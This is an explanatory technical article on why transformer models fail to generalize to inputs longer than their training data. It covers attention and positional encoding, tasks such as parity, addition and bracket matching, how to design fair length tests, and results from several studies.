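# Length generalization failures in transformer models

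## What length generalization means for a transformer

Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than a model's training length, which is the length of the longest input in its training data. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, often lack it. After training on short sequences, a transformer often answers almost perfectly up to its training length and fails beyond it. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) further trained four pretrained language models, ranging from 244 million to 64 billion parameters, to decide whether a string of 10 to 21 bits contains an odd number of ones. The models were close to perfect on those lengths, but their accuracy fell quickly on longer strings, up to 40 bits, and the largest model had much the same trouble as the smallest.

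Long examples are usually too scarce for more data to solve this problem. Anil and colleagues plotted the lengths of proofs in an archive of formal mathematics and of worked solutions in a mathematics dataset, and found few long ones in either. A model trained on such material will eventually receive a problem longer than any of its training examples.

### How a transformer computes

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. These may be words or fragments of words, but in most experiments on length they are single digits, letters and brackets. A lookup table turns each token into a vector of numbers, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. Within a layer, self-attention moves information between positions by having each position take a weighted average over the tokens up to and including itself.

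The rule for the weights comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Learned matrices turn the vector at position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Position $i$ then gives position $j$ the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ and collects the average $o_i$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

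Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax produces the weights; its exponential makes each weight positive, and its division makes them add up to 1. The sums stop at $i$ because the causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. A model that generates text from left to right needs this mask because it would otherwise have access during training to the token it is supposed to predict. Each layer computes several of these averages in parallel, then applies a small feed-forward network to each position separately.

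Input length affects attention weights through the softmax denominator, which sums over all the tokens. Suppose one token's score is 3 higher than the others, which all have the same score. It gets 69% of the weight among 10 tokens, but only 17% among 100. The same learned matrices can therefore focus attention on one token in a short input but spread it over many tokens in a long one.

The number of layers in a transformer does not change with input length. Vaswani and colleagues used six in each half of their network, and a 10,000-token input passes through as many layers as a 10-token one. Recurrent networks, the older design, update a hidden state once per token, so they take $n$ sequential steps for $n$ tokens. Transformers instead process all positions in parallel, which makes training much faster, but a single pass cannot directly run a loop whose number of iterations grows with the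 input.

Averaging also ignores order. Without the mask, the word "bites" would get the same average from "dog bites man" as from "man bites dog". A transformer therefore needs a positional encoding, a rule that supplies information about each token's position in the sequence. Vaswani and colleagues computed a pattern of sines and cosines from each token's position and added it to the token's vector. Learning a separate vector for each position worked about equally well in their translation experiments, but they preferred the sines and cosines because these "may allow the model to extrapolate" to longer sequences than those in training. Researchers have since proposed many other encodings.

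The causal mask gives a transformer some information about order, because position 3 averages over three tokens and position 4 over four. A causal transformer that relies on this alone is called NoPE, for "no positional encoding". *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) points out that such a model gives the same output for a string of two 1s as for a string of three. When every token is a 1, all the vectors being averaged are identical, so the average equals each of them, in every layer and at every position. A distinct start symbol removes this particular obstacle, because its share of an equal-weight average shrinks as the string grows.

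To produce an answer, the model converts the last position's final vector into a probability for each possible next token, emits one token, appends it to the input and runs again. It stops when it emits a special end token. Copying "cab" takes four passes, one for each letter and one for the end token. A model that writes the three letters correctly but then keeps going has failed to copy the string. Each extra pass also adds computation. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the theory, reports that a model's power increases vastly when it may write intermediate steps before its answer.

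### The tasks that researchers use

Most experiments on length generalization use a few tasks that have exact answers and can be posed at any length. The last column of the table shows what a person would have to remember while working through the input one symbol at a time.

| Task | Input | Answer | To keep in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1011 + 0110 | 10001 | one carry |
| Parity | 01101 | odd | odd or even so far |
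| Majority | 01101 | yes, mostly ones | the lead of ones over zeros |
| Copying | a b a c | a b a c | the whole string |
| Dyck-1 | ( ) | balanced | how many brackets are open |
| Dyck-2 | ( [ ) ] | not balanced | which brackets are open, in order |
| State tracking | apple, banana, cat, dog, hat; swap 1 and 5; swap 2 and 3 | hat, cat, banana, dog, apple | the current arrangement |

The binary addition example is from *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026). Parity asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Some papers, including *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019), use the name for strings with an even number of ones, which only swaps the labels. A Dyck language is the set of correctly balanced bracket strings, with one kind of bracket in Dyck-1 and two in Dyck-2. The Dyck-2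 string in the table is not balanced because the round bracket closes while the square one inside it is still open, even though each kind would be balanced on its own.

State tracking means updating a state step by step along a sequence. The five objects and two swaps in the table follow *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026), which asks for the final arrangement; *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trains models to give the arrangement after every action. With five or more objects, tracking the arrangement is as hard as any task in a broad family of state-tracking problems, because each of the others can be converted into it. Parity is the smallest case, with two states and a switch between them at each 1.

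A task's difficulty for a person is a poor guide to its difficulty for a transformer. Parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even) takes one bit of memory at any length, while majority (whether more than half the bits are ones) takes a count that grows with the string. For attention, the order of difficulty is closer to the reverse. If attention gives every bit of 01101 equal weight, the average is 3/5, which is above one half, so the majority are ones. Parity depends on the exact count, and in a string of 100 bits, 50 ones and 51 ones have opposite parities but averages of 0.50 and 0.51. Tracking five objects is also simple for a machine that processes one symbol at a time but, as Strobl and colleagues explain, difficult for one with a fixed number of layers.

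### Longer, as opposed to new

Length generalization is a model's ability to handle inputs of lengths it did not see in training. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that trains on 10-digit addition and is tested on 20-digit addition. Nearly every test of a neural network uses inputs that were absent from training, but in ordinary, in-distribution generalization those inputs have the same lengths and are of the same kind as the training data. For example, there are about $10^{20}$ pairs of 10-digit numbers, so a model that trains on some of them and correctly adds unseen pairs cannot have memorized them all.

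A transformer's accuracy on familiar lengths poorly predicts its accuracy on longer ones. Anil and colleagues trained the same model on the same parity data with different learning rates and batch sizes. The resulting models had nearly the same error on familiar lengths but very different accuracy on longer strings. Using the usual validation score to pick the model that did best on longer strings would therefore have been little better than picking at random.

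The distinction predates the use of transformers in this area. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump around left twice" that recurrent networks had to translate into sequences of actions. The best network got 99.8% right on a random split of the commands, but when networks trained on sequences of up to 22 actions were tested on sequences of 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8%. Fixing the output at the correct length raised that to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point caused much of the failure, but not all of it.

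Token count is only one measure of length. Anil and colleagues define length as the number of times the state changes on the way to the answer, which for parity is the number of ones. To separate this from token count, they fixed every string at 30 bits, trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones, and tested on strings with 1 to 30. Accuracy was 100% inside the training range and about chance outside it, even though the token count never changed.

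### A long context window is not enough

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts in one request. An input can fit in the window and still be processed wrongly. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) distinguish the window size from the input length up to which the model is correct. They consider a transformer with a window of $n$ tokens that matches the target function on all inputs up to length $n/2$, and ask whether it also matches up to length $n$. They chose the factor of two for convenience. They also require the model to solve the task wherever it starts within the window, so inputs in the training range occupy positions in the second half even though none is longer than $n/2$.

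Well within its advertised limit, a language model can accept a long text, and even repeat it, without being able to use it as well as a short one. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested this by inserting filler between the facts and the question in short problems. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model with a claimed window of 128,000 tokens, could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24.2%. GPT-4o, however, still scored 100% on adding up three variables with 30,000 tokens of blank space as filler. These results don't show a failure of length generalization in the strict sense, since the inputs may well have been shorter than the longest ones in training.

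Newer models still do worse with longer contexts. In *CL-bench* (2026), a benchmark of learning from material supplied in the prompt, most models solved roughly 25–35% of tasks with up to 4,000 tokens of context and 5–10% with 32,000 or more, though the longer tasks are also harder for other reasons. In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, Khan and T (2026) varied the input limit of a small text classifier that discards everything after 512 tokens by default. Raising the limit to 2,048 improved scores on synthetic documents by 6.2 percentage points for the released version and 21.6 for a version they had trained further on long documents. This is only one small model, but in it, allowing longer inputs is clearly different from training on them.

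### Why short examples do not settle the rule

Column addition is a rule that works at any length. For binary numbers, it goes from right to left, starting with a carry $c_0 = 0$. In column $i$, with digits $a_i$ and $b_i$, the digit written down is the remainder of $a_i + b_i + c_i$ after division by 2, and a 1 is carried to the next column if the sum is 2 or more. If there is a carry after the last column, it becomes the leading digit. For 1011 + 0110, the columns give 1, 0, 0, 0 from right to left and a final carry of 1, so the sum is 10001. Every column uses the same steps, so a child who can add 4-digit numbers correctly can add 40-digit numbers the same way.

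A transformer could in principle carry a rule over in the same way, because the same weights define a function on sequences of every length. Zhou and colleagues give an example where this works. Given the numbers 2 and 5, the model must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then an end token. The correct next token is the end token if the last number written equals the target, and otherwise it is that number plus one. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, their transformer was almost perfect on sequences of 100.

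But the training data cannot single out such a rule. Take the correct rule for inputs up to the training length, replace it with anything at all for longer inputs, and the result fits every training example just as well. This holds even if the data include every possible short input and contain no errors. What the model does on longer inputs therefore depends on which of the fitting rules training arrives at. (If the rivals are limited to programs of bounded size, a long enough training length can rule them all out, and *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) deals with how long that has to be.)

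A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training lengths but is not the general algorithm. For parity, one shortcut is to count the ones and answer "odd" if the count is an odd number up to 21, and "even" otherwise. This rule is right on every string of up to 22 bits. At 23 bits it is wrong only on the string of all ones. On random strings of 40 bits it is still right about 87% of the time, but at 100 bits it is right only about half the time. Anil and colleagues suspected that their models had learned a rule of this sort, which compares a count with fixed thresholds.

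Addition has shortcuts that are much harder to detect. Suppose a model adds column by column but drops any carry that has travelled more than 19 places. No sum of two 19-digit binary numbers needs a carry to go further, so the model gets every sum right up to that length. On random 60-digit binary numbers, it would still be wrong only about once in 50,000 sums, because long chains of carries are rare. But it would always fail when adding 1 to a string of 60 ones.

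## Setting up a test on longer inputs

A model that adds correctly except when a carry runs through many digits will pass a test made of random sums, because such carries are rare in them. Whether a test catches this kind of shortcut depends on the experimenter's choices, such as how to define length and what score counts as success. Published experiments on the same task differ in most of these choices, so their main results are hard to compare.

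### What to count as length

Most tasks can grow in more than one way. An addition problem gets longer when its numbers gain digits or when there are more numbers to add. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers on many kinds of tasks and had to pick a measure of size for each, such as bits per number for addition, pairs for brackets, and nodes for graphs. A size of 32 means 66 tokens for a bracket string but 100 for a graph.

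A bracket string can get longer without nesting any deeper. Altabaa and colleagues cap the depth at 4 or 8 in some of their tests and leave it free in others. Without a cap, depth tends to grow with length. The maximum depth of a random balanced string of $n$ pairs averages about $\sqrt{\pi n} - 1.5$, which is 9 for 32 pairs and 27 for 256. If a model fails on the uncapped strings, either the length or the depth could be the cause.

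When a model writes intermediate steps, the number of steps is another measure of length. In *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to add by writing one line per digit, each a slightly changed copy of the line before. Doubling the digits doubles the number of lines and roughly doubles the length of each, so the text becomes about four times as long. But their model only attends to the latest 500 tokens, the same number as in training. A 100-digit sum therefore has more digits and steps than the training examples, but the model attends to no more tokens at once.

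Longer inputs should not contain tokens that were absent from training, because the model has not learned what they mean. In one of Altabaa and colleagues' tasks, the input ends with a token that names a position to look up. For the test on longer inputs, they allow only the first 20 positions, so that all of these tokens occur in training. Longer inputs can also contain positions the model was not trained on. Zhou and colleagues (2023) packed several problems into each training context and shifted the starting point at random, which trained the model on every position it would later use.

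### Training range and test range

The training data should mix lengths. The counting model of Zhou and colleagues (2023) did not generalize at all when its training sequences all had the same length. Mixing lengths rules out some shortcuts that work at only one length.

Deciding how far to test is harder, because the ratio of a method's reach to its training length can vary. The clearest evidence comes from *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), by Zhou, Alon and colleagues, a different group with a different Zhou as first author. They trained separate models on decimal addition with up to 10, 20, 30 and 40 digits. The best model at each training length reached 10, 25, 45 and 100 digits respectively, so the ratio rose from 1.0 to 2.5. More data doesn't explain the rise, since the 10-digit models had four times as many training examples as the 40-digit ones.

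Their test also stopped at 100 digits, where the best model was still nearly perfect. It could hardly have gone further, because their format labels each digit with one of 102 symbols. A result like this gives only a lower bound on the length the model can handle. Finding the length at which it fails requires testing longer inputs until the score falls.

| Experiment | Training lengths | Main test length | Test inputs per length | Training runs |
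|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (2023), addition | 1 digit up to a maximum that varied | 50 digits | 320 | 20 |
| Zhou and colleagues (2024), addition | 1–40 digits | 100 digits | 1,000 | 10 |
| Hou and colleagues, addition | 2–50 digits | 100 digits | 288 | 5 |
| Altabaa and colleagues, all tasks | five sizes from 8 to 32 | up to 256 | 1,024 | 5 for each of 27 designs |

A perfect score is weaker evidence of a low error rate when the test has fewer inputs. If a model gets all of 1,000 random inputs right, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 288 inputs, it could be as high as 1%.

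### Which inputs to draw at each length

For addition, the usual practice is to draw a length first and then random digits. Drawing uniformly from all numbers below $10^{40}$ would be a mistake, since 90% of them have exactly 40 digits.

Random digits still leave a gap in the test. In a column of two random decimal digits, the digits sum to 10 or more 45% of the time, and the column then creates a carry whatever comes in from the right. If they sum to exactly 9, which 10 of the 100 possible pairs do, the column passes an incoming carry on. Otherwise the carry stops there. A carry therefore gets through the next $k$ columns with probability $0.1^k$. In a random sum of two $n$-digit numbers, the expected number of carries that get through at least $k$ columns is about

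$$(n-k) \times 0.45 \times 0.1^k$$

For 100 digits and $k = 5$ this is 0.0004. A test set of 1,000 such sums has about a one in three chance of containing a carry that gets through five columns, and for ten columns the chance is about 4 in a million. Longer numbers barely help, because ten times as many digits lengthen the longest carry by only about one column. So a random 100-digit test checks whether the model can match up the right digits across 100 columns, but it only checks carries over one or two columns, occasionally three.

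Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested models on random sums and on "hard" sums, in which the carry chain is as long as the numbers allow. In 381 + 619 = 1000, for example, the ones column creates a carry and the other two columns pass it on. They compared models that write the answer in the normal order with models that write it in reverse, starting from the ones digit. Both kinds used index hints, which are labels that mark each digit's column. After training on random sums, both did well on random 50-digit sums. On the hard sums, most of the reverse-order models were perfect once their training length exceeded 40 digits, but the normal-order models showed no length generalization, a failure that the random sums did not reveal.

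They then changed the training data using a method they call balanced carry sampling, which draws the length of the carry chain uniformly from zero to the length of the number and then draws a sum containing a chain of that length. With this training, the normal-order models also generalized strongly to hard 50-digit sums, even though these had longer carry chains than any sum in training. The earlier failure therefore came from random training sums that allowed a shortcut, not from a fixed limit of the transformer.

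The same arithmetic weakens the conclusion of Zhou and colleagues (2024) that carries are not a major obstacle to length generalization. They sorted their models' wrong answers by whether a carry was involved and found no significant difference, but they had drawn their sums at random, so the result is evidence about short carries only.

Yes-or-no tasks need a different correction. If the task is to decide whether every bit in a string is a one, a random 32-bit string qualifies only about once in four billion draws, so a model that always answers "no" would look perfect. Altabaa and colleagues instead make each bit a one with probability $2^{-1/n}$, which is 0.979 at 32 bits and 0.997 at 256. Both answers are then equally likely at every length, and the "no" strings are hard because they contain only 1.4 zeros on average.

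Good negative examples are hard to sample for bracket strings. Most random strings have unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could reject them without learning anything about nesting. Altabaa and colleagues avoid this problem by using only balanced strings. After each bracket, the model must give the full set of tokens that could legally come next.

### Exact match, per-token scores and chance

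Exact match counts an answer as correct only if every token is right, so it gets stricter as answers get longer. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a whole $n$-digit answer right with probability $p^n$. For $p = 0.99$, that is 90% at 10 digits, 67% at 40 and 37% at 100. Exact match can therefore fall steeply even when the model is as reliable on each digit as it was on short inputs.

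A per-token score separates this slow accumulation of slips from a real collapse. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found both in their 100-digit sums. With their best positional encoding, and leaving out two runs that got almost nothing right, over 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit. Models with other encodings failed to find where the sum began or ended, and stopped too early. But a per-token score is misleading by itself, because a wrong answer with only one incorrect digit out of 100 scores 99%. It makes sense to report whole-answer accuracy as well.

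Either score should come from answers the model generates by itself. During training, a model usually receives the correct earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. If the tester also supplies these tokens, an early mistake can't affect later digits, and the model doesn't determine where the answer ends.

Scores also need a comparison with chance, and chance can change with length. Altabaa and colleagues use normalized accuracy, where $a$ is the model's accuracy and $b$ is the accuracy of the best constant answer at that length:

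$$\frac{a - b}{1 - b}$$

The rescaled accuracy is $(a-b)/(1-b)$, where $a$ is the model's raw accuracy and $b$ is the accuracy of always giving the best constant answer. It is 0 for a model that only matches the best constant answer and 1 for a perfect model. For parity, $b$ is one half, so a raw accuracy of 95% becomes 90%.

One of their tasks shows why $b$ has to be worked out separately for each length. The model starts from the last symbol of a string, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of that symbol, and moves to the symbol just after it. It does this three times, and if any search fails, the right answer is a special null symbol. In strings of 8 symbols, searches fail so often that always answering "null" is right 68% of the time, but from 32 symbols on, no constant answer is right much more than 25% of the time. A model that had learned only to answer "null" would therefore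 fall from 68% raw accuracy to about 25% or less, which would look like a failure to generalize to longer inputs.

Exact match on long answers can also give credit to a model that ignores its input. With one kind of bracket and no depth limit, about a quarter of random balanced strings of a given length don't close their first bracket until the end. The same sequence of next-token sets is correct for all of these strings, so a model that always outputs it would score about a quarter on exact match.

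### How many models to train

Training starts from random weights and goes through the data in a random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so repeating the same training with a new seed gives a different model. These models usually perform about equally well on familiar lengths but can perform very differently on longer inputs. The standard demonstration is the 2024 paper by Zhou and colleagues.

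Their recipe combined index hints and reversed digits with a positional encoding that learns how attention should depend on distance, plus random gaps in the position numbers during training. They trained a transformer with 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs got more than 98% of 100-digit sums exactly right. By their count, earlier work had reached between 1.0 and 1.5 times the training length, so 2.5 times was a large step in early 2024. (The comparison is a little uneven, because they took some of the earlier figures directly from other papers and only some were also the best of ten runs.)

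All ten runs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. All of them fitted the training data almost perfectly and made no errors on familiar lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. To separate the effects of initial weights and data order, Zhou and colleagues then trained 15 more models, one for each combination of three sets of initial weights and five data orders. Results differed a lot between data orders even when the initial weights were the same, although some initial weights did well with nearly any order. Neither stronger regularization (training penalties and noise that discourage overfitting) nor a model ten times larger removed the variance.

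The evidence suggests that later methods have only partly fixed the variation between runs. Hou and colleagues trained their line-by-line adder with five different seeds and reported significant variability at longer lengths, but less than in the earlier work. It is hard to say what helped, because their model was six times larger, used a different positional encoding, wrote out its steps and had to reach only twice its training length. Testing closer to the training length may by itself make runs agree. When Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained models to write out their steps for parity on strings of up to 40 bits, all of the runs were perfect at 50 bits. The variance was still there in 2026. When Altabaa and colleagues trained models on strings with one kind of bracket and no depth limit, one run out of 135 succeeded all the way to 256 pairs.

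When runs vary this much, the reported result depends on how they are summarized. Suppose that a recipe scores 100% in a fifth of runs and zero in the rest. The mean over many runs will be about 20%, but the best of ten runs will score 100% about 89% of the time. The best run shows whether the recipe can produce a model that generalizes, which matters when testing a claim that transformers cannot do the task. The mean is closer to what someone training one model should expect, though no run in this example scores 20%.

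Zhou and colleagues (2023) report the median of 20 runs, so at least half of their models matched or exceeded the reported figure. Showing every run or stating how many succeeded is most informative. Even then, a few runs give only a very rough estimate of the success rate. For example, one success in five is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 70%.

### Choosing a model without the long inputs

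To benefit from the best of ten runs, someone has to know which one it is. All ten are perfect on familiar lengths, so the only way to find it is to test the models on long inputs with known answers.

The same problem arises within a single run. Training produces checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different steps. In the 2024 experiments, accuracy on sums of up to 30 digits settled early and stayed near perfect, while accuracy on 70 or 90 digits kept changing between checkpoints, sometimes abruptly. Choosing the checkpoint that does best on long sums therefore overstates the run's typical accuracy. If accuracy at 90 digits varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the best of 20 independent checkpoints will score about 78% on average.

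The chosen checkpoint may also score about 78% on fresh 90-digit sums, but that score no longer measures what a model learns from short examples. Selecting a checkpoint by its long-input score uses long examples to pick among the rules that fit the short ones, even if the model's weights were never updated on those long examples.

Settings such as the learning rate can leak information in the same way. Zhou and colleagues (2024) chose theirs by comparing accuracy on 100-digit sums, so their result shows how well the recipe works after some tuning at the test length. Zhou and colleagues (2023) chose their settings by what was needed to fit the training data, so the choice didn't depend on test results.

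A simple safeguard is to fix the rule for choosing a checkpoint in advance, for example by always taking the last one. Another is to set aside a middle range of lengths. A researcher could train on sums of up to 40 digits, use 60-digit sums to choose the checkpoint, and test once at 100 digits. The report must then describe the result as generalization from 60 digits to 100, because the 60-digit sums were used to select the model.

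### What to call a success

The last choice is the threshold for success. Altabaa and colleagues count a model as succeeding at a given length if its normalized accuracy is at least 90% at that length and at every shorter length they tested, including all five training sizes. Checking the shorter lengths guards against a single lucky result, and including the training sizes distinguishes a model that fails to generalize from one that never learned the task.

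The same 90% score is much more demanding for some tasks than for others. For parity, it requires 95% of the one-bit answers to be correct. For the sum of two 256-bit numbers, which is scored by exact match without normalization, it allows an average of about one wrong bit in 2,400.

For practical use, the accuracy threshold should depend on what the answers are for. If a model gets 98% of long sums right and its errors are independent, a calculation that chains 20 such sums will come out right only 67% of the time. At 90% per sum, that falls to 12%.

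## What the tests find in arithmetic, formal languages and algorithmic tasks

Transformers with a standard design and standard training data usually lose accuracy on inputs only a little longer than those they were trained on. Some of the best-known failures look the same on long inputs, but in those cases the model never learned the task on short inputs either.

### Larger models and more data

Early work on addition ran into both problems. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, trained T5, a family of pretrained transformers, on questions such as "What is 52 plus 148?" In their main tests, the training and test numbers had the same maximum number of digits. With 1,000 training examples, the accuracy of a 220-million-parameter model depended heavily on how they wrote the numbers. In ordinary notation, the model got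 no sums right from five digits up, perhaps because T5 splits numbers irregularly ("132" may become "1" and "32", while "232" becomes "23" and "2"). With a space between digits, accuracy fell to zero only at 15 digits. When a token after each digit gave its place value, so that 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0", accuracy stayed close to 100% up to 15 digits. With enough training examples, accuracy reached at least 97% in every notation.

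Nogueira and colleagues concluded that larger models, more compute and more data all appeared unable to make transformers handle numbers longer than those in training. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, the models in their experiments had 50 million to 3 billion parameters, and those trained on 15-digit sums could not add 20-digit numbers, while training on 30 digits generalized to 60. Past a certain point, extra data made little difference.

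The success at 60 digits fits the general conclusion a little awkwardly but doesn't contradict it, since a model that can add 60-digit numbers may still fail at 100 digits. With a training length of 15 digits, these models failed at 1.3 times that length, but with a training length of 30 they succeeded at twice that length. The length they could handle therefore grew faster than the training length, as Zhou and colleagues (2024) also found later.

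Model size mattered no more on other tasks than it did on addition. Besides parity, Anil and colleagues tested their four models on short Python programs in which each line sets a true-or-false variable, for example "k = not k". The model has to give the value of the variable on the last line. They trained the models on programs of 3 to 8 lines, built so that almost every line affects the answer, and tested them on programs of up to 19 lines. All four models were nearly perfect at the training lengths and got rapidly worse on longer programs, even though the largest had about 260 times as many parameters as the smallest.

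### Other networks trained on the same strings

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) provides evidence that some networks can learn a rule from short examples, even though such examples never fully determine it. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages by the memory a machine needs to recognize them. Regular languages need only a fixed number of states, context-free languages need a stack, and context-sensitive languages need a tape that the machine can read and rewrite. The experiments compared transformers with plain recurrent networks, LSTMs (a more elaborate kind of recurrent network), and recurrent networks with a stack or tape attached. All were trained on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. The table gives selected scores, in percent.

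| Task | Memory needed | Transformer | LSTM | With a stack | With a tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs | fixed | 96.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | fixed | 52.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moves around a ring | fixed | 61.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing a string | stack | 62.3 | 60.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Repeating a string | tape | 52.8 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100 |

Every recurrent network solved parity at lengths where the transformer did no better than chance, so the training strings contained enough information for some networks to learn the general rule. The transformer succeeded only on even pairs, which is an easier task than it appears. The task is to decide whether the symbol changes an even number of times along a binary string. This is true exactly when the first and last symbols match, so a model can ignore everything in between.

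Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) returned to this comparison in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, with more than 200,000 training runs. Their state-tracking task was to add a sequence of numbers modulo $m$, which is parity when $m = 2$, and they varied what the model had to write. For the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4 modulo 5, the running sums are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0. The model had to give only the final 0, all five running sums after reading the whole input, or each running sum as soon as it read the corresponding number.

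The next table shows the parity results for models trained on sequences of up to 20 bits, with all lengths equally common. It gives the smallest number of training examples from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task, and the score on 40-bit sequences after training on all the available data. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the model writes | Transformer: examples needed | Transformer: score at 40 bits | LSTM: examples needed | LSTM: score at 40 bits |
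|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | not learned | 0.00 | 64 | 1.00 |
| Running answers after the input | 744 | 0.00 | 13,400 | 0.00 |
| Running answer at each bit | 2,000 | 0.00 | 2 | 1.00 |

The transformer never learned 20-bit parity from final answers alone, so its chance score at 40 bits is not evidence about length generalization. In the other two rows, intermediate answers made the task learnable, in one case from fewer than a thousand examples, but the model still failed completely at twice the training length. The pattern held for larger moduli. The transformer's score at twice the training length stayed below 0.1 across all three kinds of supervision, all moduli up to 100 and all training lengths.

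Recurrence did not guarantee success either. The LSTM failed when it had to write all the running answers after the input, which requires it to remember the whole sequence. When it gave each answer straight away, it scored 1.00 at twice the training length for every modulus up to 15.

Some of the transformer's zero scores may come from how it encodes position. Ebrahimi and colleagues based it on GPT-2, which by default learns a separate vector for each position. Under that default, training never adjusts the vectors for positions beyond the training length, so a model can fail there whatever rule it has learned. This can't fully explain the failures on parity, because the models of Anil and colleagues encoded the distance between tokens instead and also failed.

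Another measurement by Ebrahimi and colleagues avoids the problem by staying within the training lengths. Let $N_n$ be the smallest number of examples from which a model learns sequences of length $n$ alone, and $N_{\text{joint}}$ the smallest number from which one model learns all lengths from 2 to $L$. Their sharing factor is

$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n}{N_{\text{joint}}}$$

If a model learns one step and reuses it at every length, examples of one length help it learn the others, and $\kappa$ is well above 1. For addition modulo 5 with lengths up to 10, the LSTM's $\kappa$ was far above 1 when it trained on final answers or output each running sum immediately. The transformer's $\kappa$ was about 1 or lower under all three kinds of supervision. Its lowest value was 0.28, for running sums written after the input, which means one transformer needed about 3.6 times as many examples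 as nine separate transformers combined. This suggests that the transformer was learning something close to a new solution for each length, which would leave little to carry over to a length it had never seen.

### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

The broadest recent test, by Altabaa and colleagues (October 2026), consists of two experiments on small transformers. In the first, they trained separate models at each problem size up to 256 and tested them at that same size, which shows whether the task is learnable at all. These models all had four layers and used RoPE, which encodes position by rotating queries and keys. In the second, they trained on sizes 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, using 27 designs that combined three model sizes with nine ways of encoding position.

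| Task | Learned when trained at size 256 | Trained on 8–32, correct up to 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Are all the bits ones? | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes |
| Parity | no | no |
| AND, or parity, of two fixed positions | yes | yes |
| Symbol at a position named in the input | yes | yes, for the first 20 positions |
| Binary addition | no, only small sizes | no |
| Dyck-1, depth up to 4 | yes | no |
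| Dyck-2, depth up to 4 | yes | no |
| Dyck-1, any depth | no, only up to 64 | yes, in one run |
| Dyck-2, any depth | no, only up to 64 | no |
| One-hop retrieval | yes | yes, in 5 of 27 designs |
| Two-hop retrieval | no, only at 8 | no |
| Three-hop retrieval | no | no |
| Is this edge in the graph? | no | no |
| Is there a path between two nodes? | no | no |

A "yes" in the last column means that at least one of 135 runs stayed above the 90% threshold at every size, not that training usually succeeds. Several successes also depended on the positional encoding, and no single encoding worked for every task. Removing the causal mask, where the task allowed it, made little difference on most tasks.

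Some of the tasks that models pass are also less demanding than they look, because the longer inputs mostly add material that the model can ignore. The two fixed positions are always among the first 20, so a 256-bit string only adds irrelevant bits. In one-hop retrieval, the model finds the previous occurrence of the last symbol and reports the symbol that followed it. With four symbols and no immediate repeats, that occurrence is on average only four places back. It is more than 20 places back in about one string in 2,200, however long the string is. A model that looks back no further than it did in training can therefore pass at size 256.

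Majority is a better test because the answer depends on every bit, but the 90% threshold doesn't require exact counting. At 256 bits, the threshold allows a model to get about 4.8% of strings wrong, and about 5% of random strings have exactly as many ones as zeros. So a model can pass while getting almost all of these ties wrong, as long as it gets the rest right.

The bracket results are the most surprising. With nesting limited to depth 4, the models learned both Dyck languages at every size up to 256, but none of the 135 runs for either language generalized from 32 pairs to 256. Without the limit, Dyck-1 was harder to learn at large sizes, yet one run generalized. That run used a different design from the first experiment, with no positional encoding and only a start token. The limit makes the task more demanding in one respect, because the model must detect when the depth reaches 4 and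 no further bracket may open. With one kind of bracket and no limit, it only has to determine whether any bracket is still open.

The scoring is also much stricter for brackets than for majority. An exact match on a string of 256 pairs requires 513 correct sets of next tokens. If errors are independent, a model can meet the 90% threshold only if it gets at most about one set in 4,900 wrong. A model marked "no" on a bracket task could therefore still get almost every set right.

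### Tasks that the models never learned

For several rows of the table, the failure at size 256 has little to do with length. In two-hop retrieval, for example, both hops usually cover a short distance, but the models in the first experiment could learn the task only on strings of 8 symbols.

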